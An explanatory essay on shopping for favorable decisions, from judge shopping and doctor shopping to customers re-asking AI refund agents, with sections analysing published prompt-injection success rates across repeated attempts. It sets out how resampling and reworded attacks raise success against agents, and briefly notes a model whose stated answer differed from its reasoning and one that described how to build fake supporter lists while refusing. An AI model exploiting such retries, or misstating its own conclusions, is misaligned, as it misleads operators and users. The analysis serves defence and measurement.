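# Why anonymity and cheap queries weaken defenses against shopping for a favorable AI decision

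## How people shop for a decision, and why an AI agent can be asked again

Shopping for a decision means seeking new decisions on the same case until one is favorable, then using only that one. It can work wherever the answer depends partly on who gives it, or when, and the person asking can discard answers they dislike. Courts, medical systems and immigration offices have long dealt with it and have made rules against it. Companies now also let AI agents settle requests from the public. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions, such as paying out a refund, as well as write. A customer who dislikes the agent's answer can open a new chat and ask again.

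A lawsuit in Illinois is an example of shopping for a decision in court. Two plaintiffs lost a ruling about whom they could sue, so they filed the same claims again and got a second judge. The federal appeals court wrote in *Ewing v. Carrier* (2022) that they wanted to "have two judges consider their claims, then take the more favorable".

The usual medical example is doctor shopping for opioids. McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”*, describe doctor shopping as getting the same drugs from several physicians who do not know about each other. In US pharmacy records for 2008, the most extreme 0.7% of buyers averaged 32 opioid prescriptions from 10 prescribers. These patients keep every prescription they get. The review *Health Information Technology and Doctor Shopping* also counts going from doctor to doctor for a preferred diagnosis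 as doctor shopping. That fits the definition better, because the patient keeps only one diagnosis.

The visa example is the H-1B lottery. US employers hire skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas, and for years the government drew the winners from a pool of employer registrations. The American Immigration Council's *DHS Changes H-1B Registration Process to Give Noncitizens an Equal Chance* explains that a worker registered by four employers had four entries, and so a better chance than a worker with one.

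### Choosing a judge and drawing another one

Lawyers use "judge shopping" for two practices that call for different remedies. One is choosing, in which a plaintiff studies the courts before any decision exists, files where the odds look best, and accepts the result. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026), a law review article, treats the choice of a court as an accepted litigation strategy and distinguishes it from picking the individual judge. Daniel and Alex Klerman studied both kinds of choice in challenges to US immigration policy. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), both liberal and conservative plaintiffs chose their court, but only conservative plaintiffs chose their judge.

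People redraw after a bad result, as in the Illinois case. They don't need to know which judge is lenient. Redrawing only requires that the answers vary and that nothing ties the person to the answer they got. The old visa lottery also counts as redrawing, because one winning entry was enough and the losing ones did no harm, although people submitted their entries together instead of waiting for a loss.

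With an AI agent, redrawing (asking again) is the practice that matters, because a shop usually runs only one agent and its customers can't choose among several. People who consult public chatbots can choose. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) found in *Ask Again* that switching between ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity changed the answer more than asking the same chatbot again, though asking again changed it too.

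### Why the same request can get a different answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software around it then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), a paper on hardware proofs, describes the model itself as deterministic, with the randomness added on purpose when the probabilities become text. Engineers often use this randomness by sending the same input several times, because one of the outputs may be better than the rest.

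A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Suppose that at the deciding word a model gives "deny" a probability of 95% and "approve" 5%, or odds of 19 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 361 to 1, and the chance of "approve" falls to about 0.3%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, though some variation remains. An agent that reasons in writing before it decides also makes many random choices along the way, and an unusual word early on can change the course of the whole argument.

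Resampling means running the same model again on the same or nearly the same request to get a new random output. *Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) presents a teaching app built around it, a short version of the game Twenty Questions. The app's instructions tell the model that it is thinking of an object but never name one. In the published example, the player had already learned that the object was man-made, and then asked "Is it relatively small?" The player sent the question 16 times with exactly the same history, and the model answered "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. It justified "yes" by saying the object was compact enough to carry, and "no" by saying it was typically too large. The player then kept a "no", dropped the other answers and continued. That game ended with a car, while the original had ended with a lamp.

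This is a single demonstration with one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a deliberately vague question. Tufino adds that a plain question such as "Is it man-made?" gets steadier answers. Still, a shopper would keep the rare "no" and ignore the other fourteen answers.

Asking an AI agent again works so smoothly because the model has no memory of its earlier answers and works only from the text in each request. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because the application stores the dialogue and sends it along every time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's guide for developers, describes this as the default for its Claude models. (A test feature can hold a conversation on Anthropic's side, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.) A refusal therefore reaches the next session only if the operator, the company that runs the agent, has software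 that puts it there, whereas a human clerk might recognize the caller's voice.

*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports interviews with 20 users of the assistant Copilot. They commonly believed that a reworded question would get a new answer, but that the same question asked later would get the same answer unless its sources had changed. The second belief probably keeps some people from trying again for now, but it is a weak safeguard because accidentally repeating a question once and getting a different answer is enough to correct it.

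How often the answer changes depends heavily on the system and the question. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected 60,000 responses in July 2026 without logging in, sending each of 200 prompts 50 times per chatbot and country. Two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. The answers were lists of products, treatments, facts and the like, and many depended on taste, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a ruling under a written policy would change.

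Agents with a task to finish are a closer match. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, illustrate the problem with an imagined airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and denies the other two. They also tested 15 real models, running each one five times on every task, with the temperature at zero where they could set it. Some of the tasks were customer-service requests involving refunds and rebookings. Each task scores (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed, so the score is 1 when all the runs agree and 0 at an even split. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the group posts its results, the models' averages range from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split 0.04, so even the best average means that the runs disagreed on somewhere between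 14% and 20% of tasks. Success at a whole task is broader than a yes or no on one claim, but a shopper refused by an agent this inconsistent might get a different answer by asking again.

Some hosted decision models, which return a choice from a fixed list or a probability instead of free text, are much more consistent across repeated requests. One of them, Jev, changed 4 of 510 labels on an identical repeat, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026). *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared several such models by sending 50 requests twice. Four models made the same choice every time, and another did so in 96% of pairs. Their probabilities still varied slightly, by as much as 0.07 for Jev. A claim right at the cutoff could therefore get a different decision on a repeat, but a clear one would almost certainly get the same answer. An operator who used a model like this would remove most of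 the benefit of sending an identical request twice.

### What holds people back

Frequent airline travelers use a method called "hang up, call back", which is close to asking an AI agent again. Elliott (2019), in *How do you fix your most common travel problems?*, tells of an office manager who tried to book an award ticket by phone. When the agent said no, he politely ended the call and phoned again, and the next agent said yes. Elliott also explains that the method fails when the next agent can see what the last one said. Large companies attach caller ID information to the reservation, and travel insurers document every call. View from the Wing, the blog that published *American Agent Fixed a 204,000-Mile Award Mistake In 3 minutes*, still recommends the method but warns against arguing, because an irritated agent may leave a note telling later agents not to help.

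Human defenses rely on the two things that limit this traveler. A try, meaning one request for a decision on a case, takes some time or effort, even if only half an hour on hold, and somebody can trace it to the person who made it.

Institutions have built five main defenses on that footing:

- Random assignment has a court draw the judge by lot, so that a litigant who wants a different judge has to start another case.
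- Filing fees put a price on every new attempt, whether or not it succeeds.
- Identity checks stop one person from appearing as several, which is why the H-1B lottery switched in 2024 to selecting workers by passport number, so that extra employer registrations no longer improved anyone's chances, as AILA's *The New Beneficiary-Centric H-1B Registration Process* describes.
- Record linkage, which means recognizing that records held in different places concern the same person or case, lets a doctor see what other doctors have already prescribed.
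- Precedent and final decisions bind later judges to an earlier answer, or bar the second case altogether.

An AI agent that serves the public weakens both supports. Sending a message takes the customer a few seconds, or no time at all if a script sends it. The operator pays for the computing, which can also be very cheap. At Jev's published price of $0.042 per million input tokens, reading a 1,000-token claim costs about four thousandths of a cent. Tracing fails when the customer comes back with a new account or name that the operator cannot connect to the earlier ones. If a service requires only an email address to open an account, a determined customer can open as many accounts as they like.

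### A refund agent with invented numbers

An imaginary shop uses an AI agent to rule on refund claims. In fresh runs, the agent approves a bad claim, one the shop's policy doesn't allow, 5% of the time and a good claim 90% of the time. The approval chance p is the probability that one fresh try on a given case ends in approval. The stake v is what an approval is worth to the customer, here $60. The cost per try c is everything one more try costs the customer in money, time and risk, here $0.01. All these figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

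On a single try the agent refuses a bad claim with probability 1 − p, or 95%. If the runs are independent, the chance that it refuses N times in a row is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one approval is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The bad claim's chance of being approved at least once is 64% after 20 tries and 95% after 60, and 60 tries cost the customer 60 cents. These figures assume that each try is independent, which is reasonable for a model that starts every session without memory of the last. It would be less reasonable for clerks who share an office and talk.

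Researchers who test AI systems call this quantity pass@k, the chance of success on at least one of k attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analysis, reports it alongside a stricter measure that requires every attempt to be correct. A customer with a bad claim needs only one approval, so pass@k describes the customer's chances. The shop has to meet the stricter measure, because it keeps its $60 only if it refuses on all twenty tries, which happens just 36% of the time.

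Asking again helps only if p is the chance of approval for a given case, not just the average across cases. In the imaginary shop, every bad claim has a 5% chance of approval on every run. Another agent might always approve the same 5% of bad claims and always refuse the rest. An audit that ran each claim once would find the same error rate in both, but nobody would gain by asking the second agent again. Rabanser and colleagues draw this distinction between agents that are right 60% of the time, and they consider one that always fails on the same tasks far easier to manage.

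Honest customers also benefit from a second try. The agent refuses one good claim in ten, so asking again raises the chance of approval from 90% to 99%. A shop that never reviewed a claim twice would stop the customer who asks sixty times, but it would also leave a tenth of its honest claimants with a wrong answer and no way to challenge it.

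## How much repeated asking gains

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes that every case has the same approval chance p. Testing this assumption requires data on how often repeated attempts succeed, and companies that run refund or support agents don't seem to publish any. The closest substitute comes from security tests, in which developers check whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in an email, a web page or other text it reads. Some developers publish the success rates of these attacks, called prompt injections, in a system card, the document about a model's testing that accompanies its release. An attacker is in much the same position as a shopper, since both need only one success and lose little by failing.

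Only some of these reports break the results down by number of attempts. VentureBeat compared four developers in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic reported how success rises with more attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta did not report how success changes with more attempts.

### Measured gains fall short of the formula

For its Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic had the security company Gray Swan measure how often prompt injections succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rate would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. That estimate is roughly right for ten attempts but much too high for a hundred.

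Later cards use a different Gray Swan benchmark and stop at 15 attempts. With the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic published figures for its own models and competitors' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude Fable 5.1 card, released in September 2026, uses a version of the benchmark with 37 scenarios instead of 28. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | Several attempts | Formula |
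|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, larger benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, larger benchmark | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, larger benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

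The measured rate is lower than the formula gives in every row. Rounding could explain the gap for Fable 5.1, since a published 0.1% may stand for anything from 0.05% to 0.15%. The gaps for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts are far too large to be rounding. VentureBeat reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a graphical interface without safeguards. The measured rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, where the formula gives practically 100%.

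Opus 5 appears twice because its rate after 15 attempts more than doubled between the two system cards. The set of attacks had changed, and an older model answered some of the requests in the later test. Such a success rate describes a model on a particular mix of cases, so a shop can't take its own p from a system card.

Gray Swan has since started an independent tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the most resistant models in December 2026 were Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, which failed within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time.

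### Why more tries add less and less

The most likely explanation is that p differs from case to case. Suppose p is 10% in half of all cases and 0 in the other half. The average is 5%, so a test that tries each case once would give much the same result as the one for Opus 4.5. Within ten tries, 33% of all cases succeed. Within a hundred, 50% do, and the share never goes higher because asking again never works where p is 0.

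If case i has approval chance pᵢ and the tries on it are independent, the share of cases that succeed within N tries is

average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

When p varies between cases, putting its average into the basic formula gives an upper limit, 1 − (1 − average p)^N, on the average chance of getting at least one approval in N tries. This follows from Jensen's inequality. The chance of N refusals in a row, (1 − p)^N, is a convex function of p, so its average over unequal cases is at least as large as its value at the average p.

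The gap between the true figure and that limit depends on N. While N times p is small in every case, each extra try adds about p to the chance of success, so only the average p matters. Once the easy cases have succeeded, further tries on them add nothing, and the overall success rate rises more slowly.

A mix of two groups fits the Opus 4.5 numbers well. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the rest, the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. The fit is weak evidence for that exact split, because it uses two adjustable numbers to match three measurements. The remaining 37% of cases might have a tiny chance per attempt instead of none. If that chance were 0.02%, they would add less than one percentage point to the success rate after 100 attempts, but 86% of them would succeed within 10,000.

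With the half-and-half split, customers of the imaginary refund shop who tried 20 times would succeed on 44% of bad claims instead of 64%, and those who tried 60 times would succeed on 50% instead of 95%.

### Cases that never give way

Counts of the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded are more direct evidence that p varies. Anthropic reports such counts in the Opus 5 card. One test of agents that use a web browser made ten attempts on each of 129 scenarios. Against the older Claude Opus 4.8, with its reasoning mode on and without the usual safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded. If attempts had had that same chance in every scenario, at least one would have succeeded in about 126 of the 129, but this happened in only 81. Within those 81, about half of all attempts succeeded.

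The results for Opus 5 on a graphical interface are even more lopsided. The test consisted of 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all. About 15 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If attempts had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, the successes would have been spread over about nine. When Anthropic reported the test again in September, all five successes were also in a single scenario.

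The rate also varies by type of task. After 15 attempts, Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0% overall, 4.1% for work on a graphical interface, 0.3% for coding, and 0.0% for tasks that use other software tools.

The average error rate and the gain from shopping can even move in opposite directions. In a coding test that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5, an added filter lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Differences this small may be due to chance. Still, an operator who watches only the average could make an agent a little more accurate while giving persistent customers more claims they can win.

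### What a refusal tells the person asking

Shoppers don't know the p of their own case, but each refusal is evidence that it is low. In the half-and-half example, the first try has a 5% chance of success. After ten refusals, the probability that the case belongs to the group with p = 10% has dropped from 50% to 26%, so the next try has only a 2.6% chance. After thirty refusals, the next try's chance is 0.4%.

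The Opus 4.5 figures show the same pattern. In about 66% of cases, the first ten attempts all failed, and in 44% of those, at least one of the next ninety succeeded. That is roughly a 0.65% chance of success per attempt, about a seventh of the chance at the start.

Whether this makes people stop depends on how much money or time another try takes. A 0.65% chance of a $60 refund is worth 39 cents, and another try in the imaginary shop costs one cent, so a customer who reasoned this way would keep going long after the tenth refusal. Someone who had to spend half an hour on hold for each try would probably have given up by then.

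### When the request changes between tries

These security tests only approximate resampling, because their attempts may differ from one another. Some tests draw on a collection of different attacks, and others let the attacker revise the text after a failure. When a customer resends an identical claim, only the model's random choices change.

A changed input can succeed where any number of identical repeats would fail. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports results for two automated attackers that Gray Swan ran on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 with reasoning on, the older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, and at least once in 27 of the scenarios. The stronger one succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in all 40. So the 13 scenarios that had withstood 200 attempts by the older attacker were vulnerable to different text. Anthropic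 considers the stronger attacker an unrealistically hard test because it had trained on the same scenarios it attacked. A customer hasn't had that training but can reword a claim or add a detail, so a claim with a p of zero in one wording may still succeed in another.

The same caution applies to a long run of failures. Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed a case in June in which 6,000 injection attempts had all failed. If those attempts were independent and alike, statisticians' "rule of three" would put the chance that another such attempt succeeds below 3/6,000, or 0.05%, with 95% confidence. The rule doesn't cover other kinds of attempts, and Willison objected that the failures give no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

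However, a borderline refund claim could easily have a higher p than a prompt injection has against a current model. Developers train their models specifically to resist hidden instructions, whereas a refund claim is an ordinary request that the agent is supposed to approve when it is good. The flattening of the curve probably applies to refund claims more than the exact rates do.

Sometimes the model itself changes between tries. In Fable 5.1's browser test, safety filters passed the session to an older model in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successes. That works out to a success rate of about 12% when an older model took over and about 1% otherwise. The content of the session triggered the switch, so sending the same text again would often lead to the same model. If a shop instead moved customers between models to save money, a customer who asked again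 could get a more lenient model by chance.

### Sending the same request again

Some tests repeat an unchanged request, but the published averages usually don't show how much a shopper could gain by asking again. In one test of its coding agent, Anthropic sent each of 61 prohibited requests to the model ten times, and Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the time. The same average would result if the model always refused 51 of the requests and always accepted the other ten, in which case asking again would gain nothing, or if every request had a 16.4% chance of acceptance on each try, in which case ten tries would succeed at least once 83% of the time.

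Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time in the same test. A model that always gave the same answer to the same request would score 90.2% if it refused 55 of the 61 requests and 91.8% if it refused 56. So if all 610 runs counted, Claude Mythos 5.1 must have refused at least one request in some runs but not in others.

The share of labels that change between two runs also doesn't show how much a shopper could gain by asking repeatedly. When a case has approval chance p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Jev changed 0.8% of its labels on an identical repeat. If we treat the labels as simple approvals and refusals, every case could have a 0.4% chance of approval, and 20 tries would then succeed about 8% of the time. Alternatively, 1.6% of the cases could have a 50% chance of approval while the rest never change. A shopper would then get approval in nearly all of that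 1.6% within a few tries, but would gain nothing by asking again in the other cases.

Running each case more times helps, but detecting a small chance of approval per run, p, takes many runs. A bad claim with p = 5% is refused five times in a row 77% of the time, so a five-run test like the one by Rabanser and colleagues would usually count it as consistent. A tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one approval for that claim, and 299 runs for a claim with p = 1%.

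When a decision depends on whether a score passes a cutoff, the result can change even if the model's reasoning stays the same. While reviewing training records for Opus 5, Anthropic found a run in which the model had to rate how likely some code was to compile. The model repeatedly settled on 0.85 in its reasoning, then answered 0.82. If the cutoff had been 0.84, that slip would have turned a pass into a fail. This is a single example, and Anthropic describes such mismatches as less common than overconfident answers.

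Asking again within the same chat differs from starting a new one, because the model reads its earlier refusal. In tests with election-related requests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 generally kept refusing when a user reframed the same harmful request several times. In one case, though, it kept declining to produce a list of made-up supporters while describing how someone could put one together. A customer whose first chat went badly probably has a better chance in a new chat than by continuing the first.

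### What nobody has measured

No one appears to have published a count of how many customers ask a company's AI agent again until it agrees, or of how often this works. The travelers who "hang up, call back" are dealing with human agents. Lab tests can estimate p, but not how many people would try again or how many of those people have a bad claim.

The lack of data on repeat attempts isn't surprising. To count them, a company has to know that two chats came from the same person or concerned the same claim, which anonymous accounts hide. Neither customers who succeed by asking repeatedly nor companies that notice have much reason to disclose it.

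An operator could measure how much repeated asking gains without identifying anyone. It could run its agent 60 times on each claim in a sample of refused claims, with payouts switched off, and have staff check which claims deserved approval. For 1,000 claims, that means 60,000 runs. This would show how many bad claims have a p high enough to make asking again worthwhile, and how many good claims the agent had refused by bad luck.

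## Random assignment

A litigant's chance of winning depends partly on the judge, much as a customer's chance of a refund depends partly on which run of the model decides the request. US federal trial courts respond by assigning judges at random. *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) explains how this works across the 94 federal districts, which have more than 600 judges in total. Each district sets its own assignment rules, and almost all use some form of random draw. If a district has several divisions, the draw usually includes only the judges in the division where the plaintiff filed.

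Under random assignment, plaintiffs learn which judge they have drawn only after filing. They can still pick a court whose judges they like on average, but they can't pick the most favorable judge in it. Some try to get around this by forcing extra draws. Judge Liles Burke collected examples from earlier cases in *Order* (2025), a ruling on judge shopping from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama. One lawyer filed thirteen nearly identical suits and dismissed all but one. Other litigants tried to make the judge step aside and force a new draw by suing or threatening the judge, or by hiring a lawyer with a personal connection to the judge. Burke objected that such tactics waste the time of judges and staff, and that tolerating them favors people "willing to see what they can get away with".

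Random assignment also requires more than one judge to choose from. Starting in 2019, the federal court division in Amarillo, Texas, had a single judge, so litigants who wanted to block a national policy could file there and know who would hear their case. In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, recommended that courts choose a judge at random from the whole district in cases that could block a state or federal policy. The recommendation isn't binding, and Amarillo's district declined to follow it that month.

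The Klermans studied challenges to immigration policy and found no sign that judge shopping had been reduced by the recommendation or by *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that restricted nationwide court orders against a policy. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, they describe the evidence as limited. They propose drawing judges from the whole country for cases of national importance.

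### What happened when Waco began drawing judges

The best evidence that random assignment deters people from shopping for a judge comes from patent cases in Waco, Texas. From late 2018 to mid-2022, patent owners who filed there were practically certain to get Alan Albright, the division's only district judge. He was a former patent litigator and had publicly invited patent cases. Waco received about one patent suit a month in the year before he arrived, and a quarter of all patent suits in the country in 2021.

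On July 25, 2022, the chief judge of the Western District of Texas ordered new patent cases filed in Waco to be randomly assigned among the district's twelve active judges. Albright's share of these cases fell from 100% to 11% on average. New filings fell by 71%, from 76 to 22 a month.

Patent filings might have fallen for other reasons, so Ganglmair and colleagues compared the Western District with all other federal districts in the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the order, filings in the Western District would have changed as they did elsewhere. They also built a synthetic control by combining filings from the next ten most popular patent districts so that the mix resembled the Western District before the order. After the order, filings in the synthetic control stayed roughly level, while those in the Western District dropped sharply.

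Most of the patent owners who had been filing in the district stopped bringing new cases there rather than moving to its other divisions, such as Austin. Companies that specialize in enforcing patents were particularly likely to leave.

The paper's model of this choice is simple. Let A be what a plaintiff gains from having Albright instead of a typical judge, and B what the plaintiff could gain by suing somewhere else, after the cost of moving. Before the order, a plaintiff with a case worth bringing filed in Waco if A ≥ B. Afterwards the condition was

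ρA ≥ B

where ρ is the probability of drawing Albright. In the model, A comes from a lower risk that the patent is declared invalid. With the paper's illustrative numbers, A is about 6% of what the plaintiff would win at trial. When ρ drops from 1 to 0.1, the expected advantage drops to about 0.6%, and even a slightly better opportunity elsewhere outweighs it.

The lottery also made it possible to test whether Albright handled cases differently or just attracted different ones. Among randomly assigned cases, his had earlier trial dates. Defendants before him also filed fewer motions to pause the case during a patent office review, and fewer motions claiming that the invention was not eligible for a patent.

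These results come from one district, one kind of lawsuit and one unusually popular judge, so a lottery elsewhere might have a smaller effect. The analysis also leaves out related cases, in which a patent owner sues over a patent already at issue in a pending case, because those go to the judge who has the earlier case. The chart of monthly filings leaves them out only after the order, so part of the measured fall may come from the change in counting. Two of the three researchers acknowledge funding from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, which patent owners often sue. Court filings are public, though, so others can check the numbers.

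The order stopped plaintiffs from choosing Albright, but it also gave them a reason to refile. Before July 2022, a plaintiff who disliked one of his rulings gained nothing by filing again in Waco, because Albright would get the new case too. After the order, a new filing could bring a different judge. If plaintiffs could have dropped and refiled cases freely, an 11% chance of getting Albright would have grown to 90% within 20 filings, by the same formula as for the refund agent. Instead, filings fell by more than two thirds, which suggests that most plaintiffs expected to be stuck with the first judge they were assigned.

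### Dropping the defendants and suing them again

Some plaintiffs in the Northern District of Illinois, which covers Chicago, don't accept the first judge they get. They bring Schedule A cases, in which the owner of a trademark, patent or copyright sues many online sellers at once and lists them in an attachment named Schedule A. Judges there disagree about joinder, the rules on when a plaintiff may sue several defendants together. According to *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for “Willfully Abusive” and “Egregious” SAD Scheme*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, some judges allow dozens or hundreds of seemingly unrelated sellers in one case, while others make such cases practically impossible. Plaintiffs find out which kind of judge they have only after filing.

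In *Judge Shopping & Schedule A (Guest Blog Post)*, Sarah Fackrell (2026), a law professor in Chicago, describes how some plaintiffs respond when random assignment gives them a judge they don't want. They immediately drop all the defendants except one. Then they file a new case against the sellers they dropped, and the court draws a new judge. Some repeat this until they get a judge they want. Fackrell calls this "defendant pinching", after a way of cheating at roulette in which the player secretly reduces a bet once the ball has landed.

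A plaintiff gives up little by refiling. Suppose half the judges accept large joint cases, and a plaintiff wants to sue 100 sellers. One filing has a 50% chance of reaching a judge who accepts them, and four filings have a 94% chance of reaching at least one. Each failed filing removes one seller from the group, so after three failures the plaintiff can still sue the other 97 together in the fourth case.

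When judges have asked about the maneuver, some plaintiffs have said they were only complying with each judge's view of joinder. That explains why they drop defendants after a judge rejects a joint case, but not why they then sue the same sellers jointly again. A plaintiff who accepted the first judge's view could sue each seller separately, although it would have to pay a filing fee for each case. Fackrell argues that the motive matters less than the result, which is that most of these claims move from skeptical judges to more accommodating ones.

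Judge Blakey of the same court ruled more harshly in January 2026, in a case brought by Marshall Amplification. He wrote that naming the same group of defendants in new cases until the company drew a sympathetic judge was a "willful abuse of the judicial process". He reasoned that if the company believed it could properly sue these sellers together, it could have argued the point before any of the earlier judges and appealed if it lost. He dismissed the case with prejudice, so the company can't bring those claims again.

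Eric Goldman's blog calls this penalty far too weak and argues that judges who find such an abuse should at least report the lawyers to the state bar. The dismissal is final for those sellers, so it prevents further redraws against them. But a law firm that handles many such cases might accept an occasional loss and keep redrawing, especially when most redraws go unpunished.

Whether a second filing gets a new random assignment depends partly on what the plaintiff tells the court about the earlier case and on how the court handles related cases. A court that doesn't notice the overlap will treat the dispute as new. Fackrell reports that some plaintiffs have since switched to cutting the case down to one defendant, waiting a while, and then dropping that one too. Many of the records are sealed, so she can't tell for certain whether they refile the claims, but she expects that they do.

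### A disputed redraw in Alabama

A case from Alabama raised the question of whether lawyers may ever drop a lawsuit to avoid a judge. In April 2022 the state made it a crime to provide certain medical treatments to transgender minors, and two teams of lawyers sued to block the law. *Final Report of Inquiry* (Proctor, Watkins and Beaverstock, 2023) gives a timeline of what followed.

The first team filed in the Northern District of Alabama. The lottery assigned its case to a judge who stepped aside, then to a magistrate judge whom not all the parties consented to, and then to Judge Annemarie Axon. The second team filed in the Middle District and tried to get a particular judge there by marking its suit as related to one of his closed cases and phoning his office. The Middle District instead transferred the suit to the Northern District, where the lottery assigned it to Burke. Axon was in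 the middle of a long criminal trial, and at 4:41 on a Friday afternoon she transferred the first team's case to Burke too. By 6:33 that evening, both teams had dropped their lawsuits.

The second team gave up. The first found new plaintiffs and filed again in the Middle District, but that case ended up with Burke too. The lawyers had wanted an emergency order against the law from the start, and he then granted one. ABA Journal's *Alabama can enforce ban on transition treatment for transgender minors* reports that an appeals court later allowed the state to enforce the law.

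Meanwhile, the chief judges of Alabama's three federal districts had set up a panel of three judges, Proctor and two colleagues, to investigate. The panel took sworn testimony from all 39 lawyers involved and concluded in October 2023 that some had deliberately tried to get around random assignment. It found misconduct by eleven lawyers and left the consequences to Burke, the judge they had tried to avoid.

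In February 2025 Burke publicly reprimanded two lawyers from the team that refiled, Melody Eagan and Jeffrey Doss, removed them from the case, and referred them to the state bar. He also reprimanded Carl Charles, a lawyer from the team that did not refile, and fined him $5,000 after finding that he had misled the panel about the phone call to the judge's office. The other eight lawyers received no sanctions. Prosecutors then charged Charles with lying to the panel, according to Reuters' *LBGTQ rights lawyer indicted for lying during Alabama 'judge shopping' inquiry* (2025). The court later dismissed the charge in a sealed order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge-Shopping Indictment in Alabama Dropped in Sealed Order* (2026).

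Eagan and Doss argued that the rules plainly allowed what they had done. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff drop a case without the court's permission until the other side files an answer or asks for judgment without a trial. Courts have called this right "absolute", and the rule makes no exception for plaintiffs who dislike their judge. (A separate provision limits how often a plaintiff can drop the same claim.) The lawyers could also cite a 2009 decision in which the federal appeals court for New York held that a plaintiff may drop a case for any reason, and that doing so to escape a judge is not in itself punishable.

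They also denied interfering with a lottery. They said they had accepted all three random assignments and dropped the case only when Axon sent it directly to Burke.

Burke rejected both arguments in the order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama. In his view, Rule 41 entitles a plaintiff to end a case, but it doesn't protect lawyers from punishment if they use that right in bad faith. He relied on a 1990 Supreme Court decision that allowed sanctions after a voluntary dismissal, and on a 2003 decision against manipulating the choice of judge from the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Alabama. He considered the New York case different because the lower court there had not properly found that the law firm acted in bad faith, and because the firm had a legitimate reason to move its case. On the lottery argument, he noted that the second team's case had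 reached him at random and that the lawyers had expected a single judge to hear both cases.

To test the lawyers' reading of Rule 41, Burke asked Eagan about several imaginary cases. In one, a lawyer files twelve lawsuits with twelve sets of plaintiffs, fails to draw the judge he wants, drops all twelve and files twelve more. Eagan agreed that Rule 41 would protect this. If lawyers did such things regularly, Burke wrote, random assignment would be "functionally useless". In a court with ten judges, a lawyer would have a 72% chance of drawing the judge he wanted with twelve filings, and a 92% chance with 24.

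However, a tactic can defeat the purpose of a lottery without breaking the rules, and several scholars think this one was legal. Katherine Macfarlane, a law professor who studies judge shopping, points out that the rules let plaintiffs drop a case once and still refile it, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Katherine Macfarlane Weighs in on Federal Judge Shopping Rules*. She was the lead author of a brief supporting the sanctioned lawyers' appeal. Law Dork's *Alabama federal judges forced LGBTQ advocates into a long, secretive "inquiry"* goes further and treats the judges' investigation itself as an abuse of power.

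The appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, and Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al* lists the main steps. In August 2025 seven law professors urged the court to overturn the sanctions, arguing that federal law does not forbid judge shopping and that the order could discourage lawyers, especially those who work for free. In December the judges behind the sanctions defended them. On January 30, 2026, two of the lawyers replied that the judges were trying to rewrite the federal rules. The Eleventh Circuit does not appear to have ruled since.

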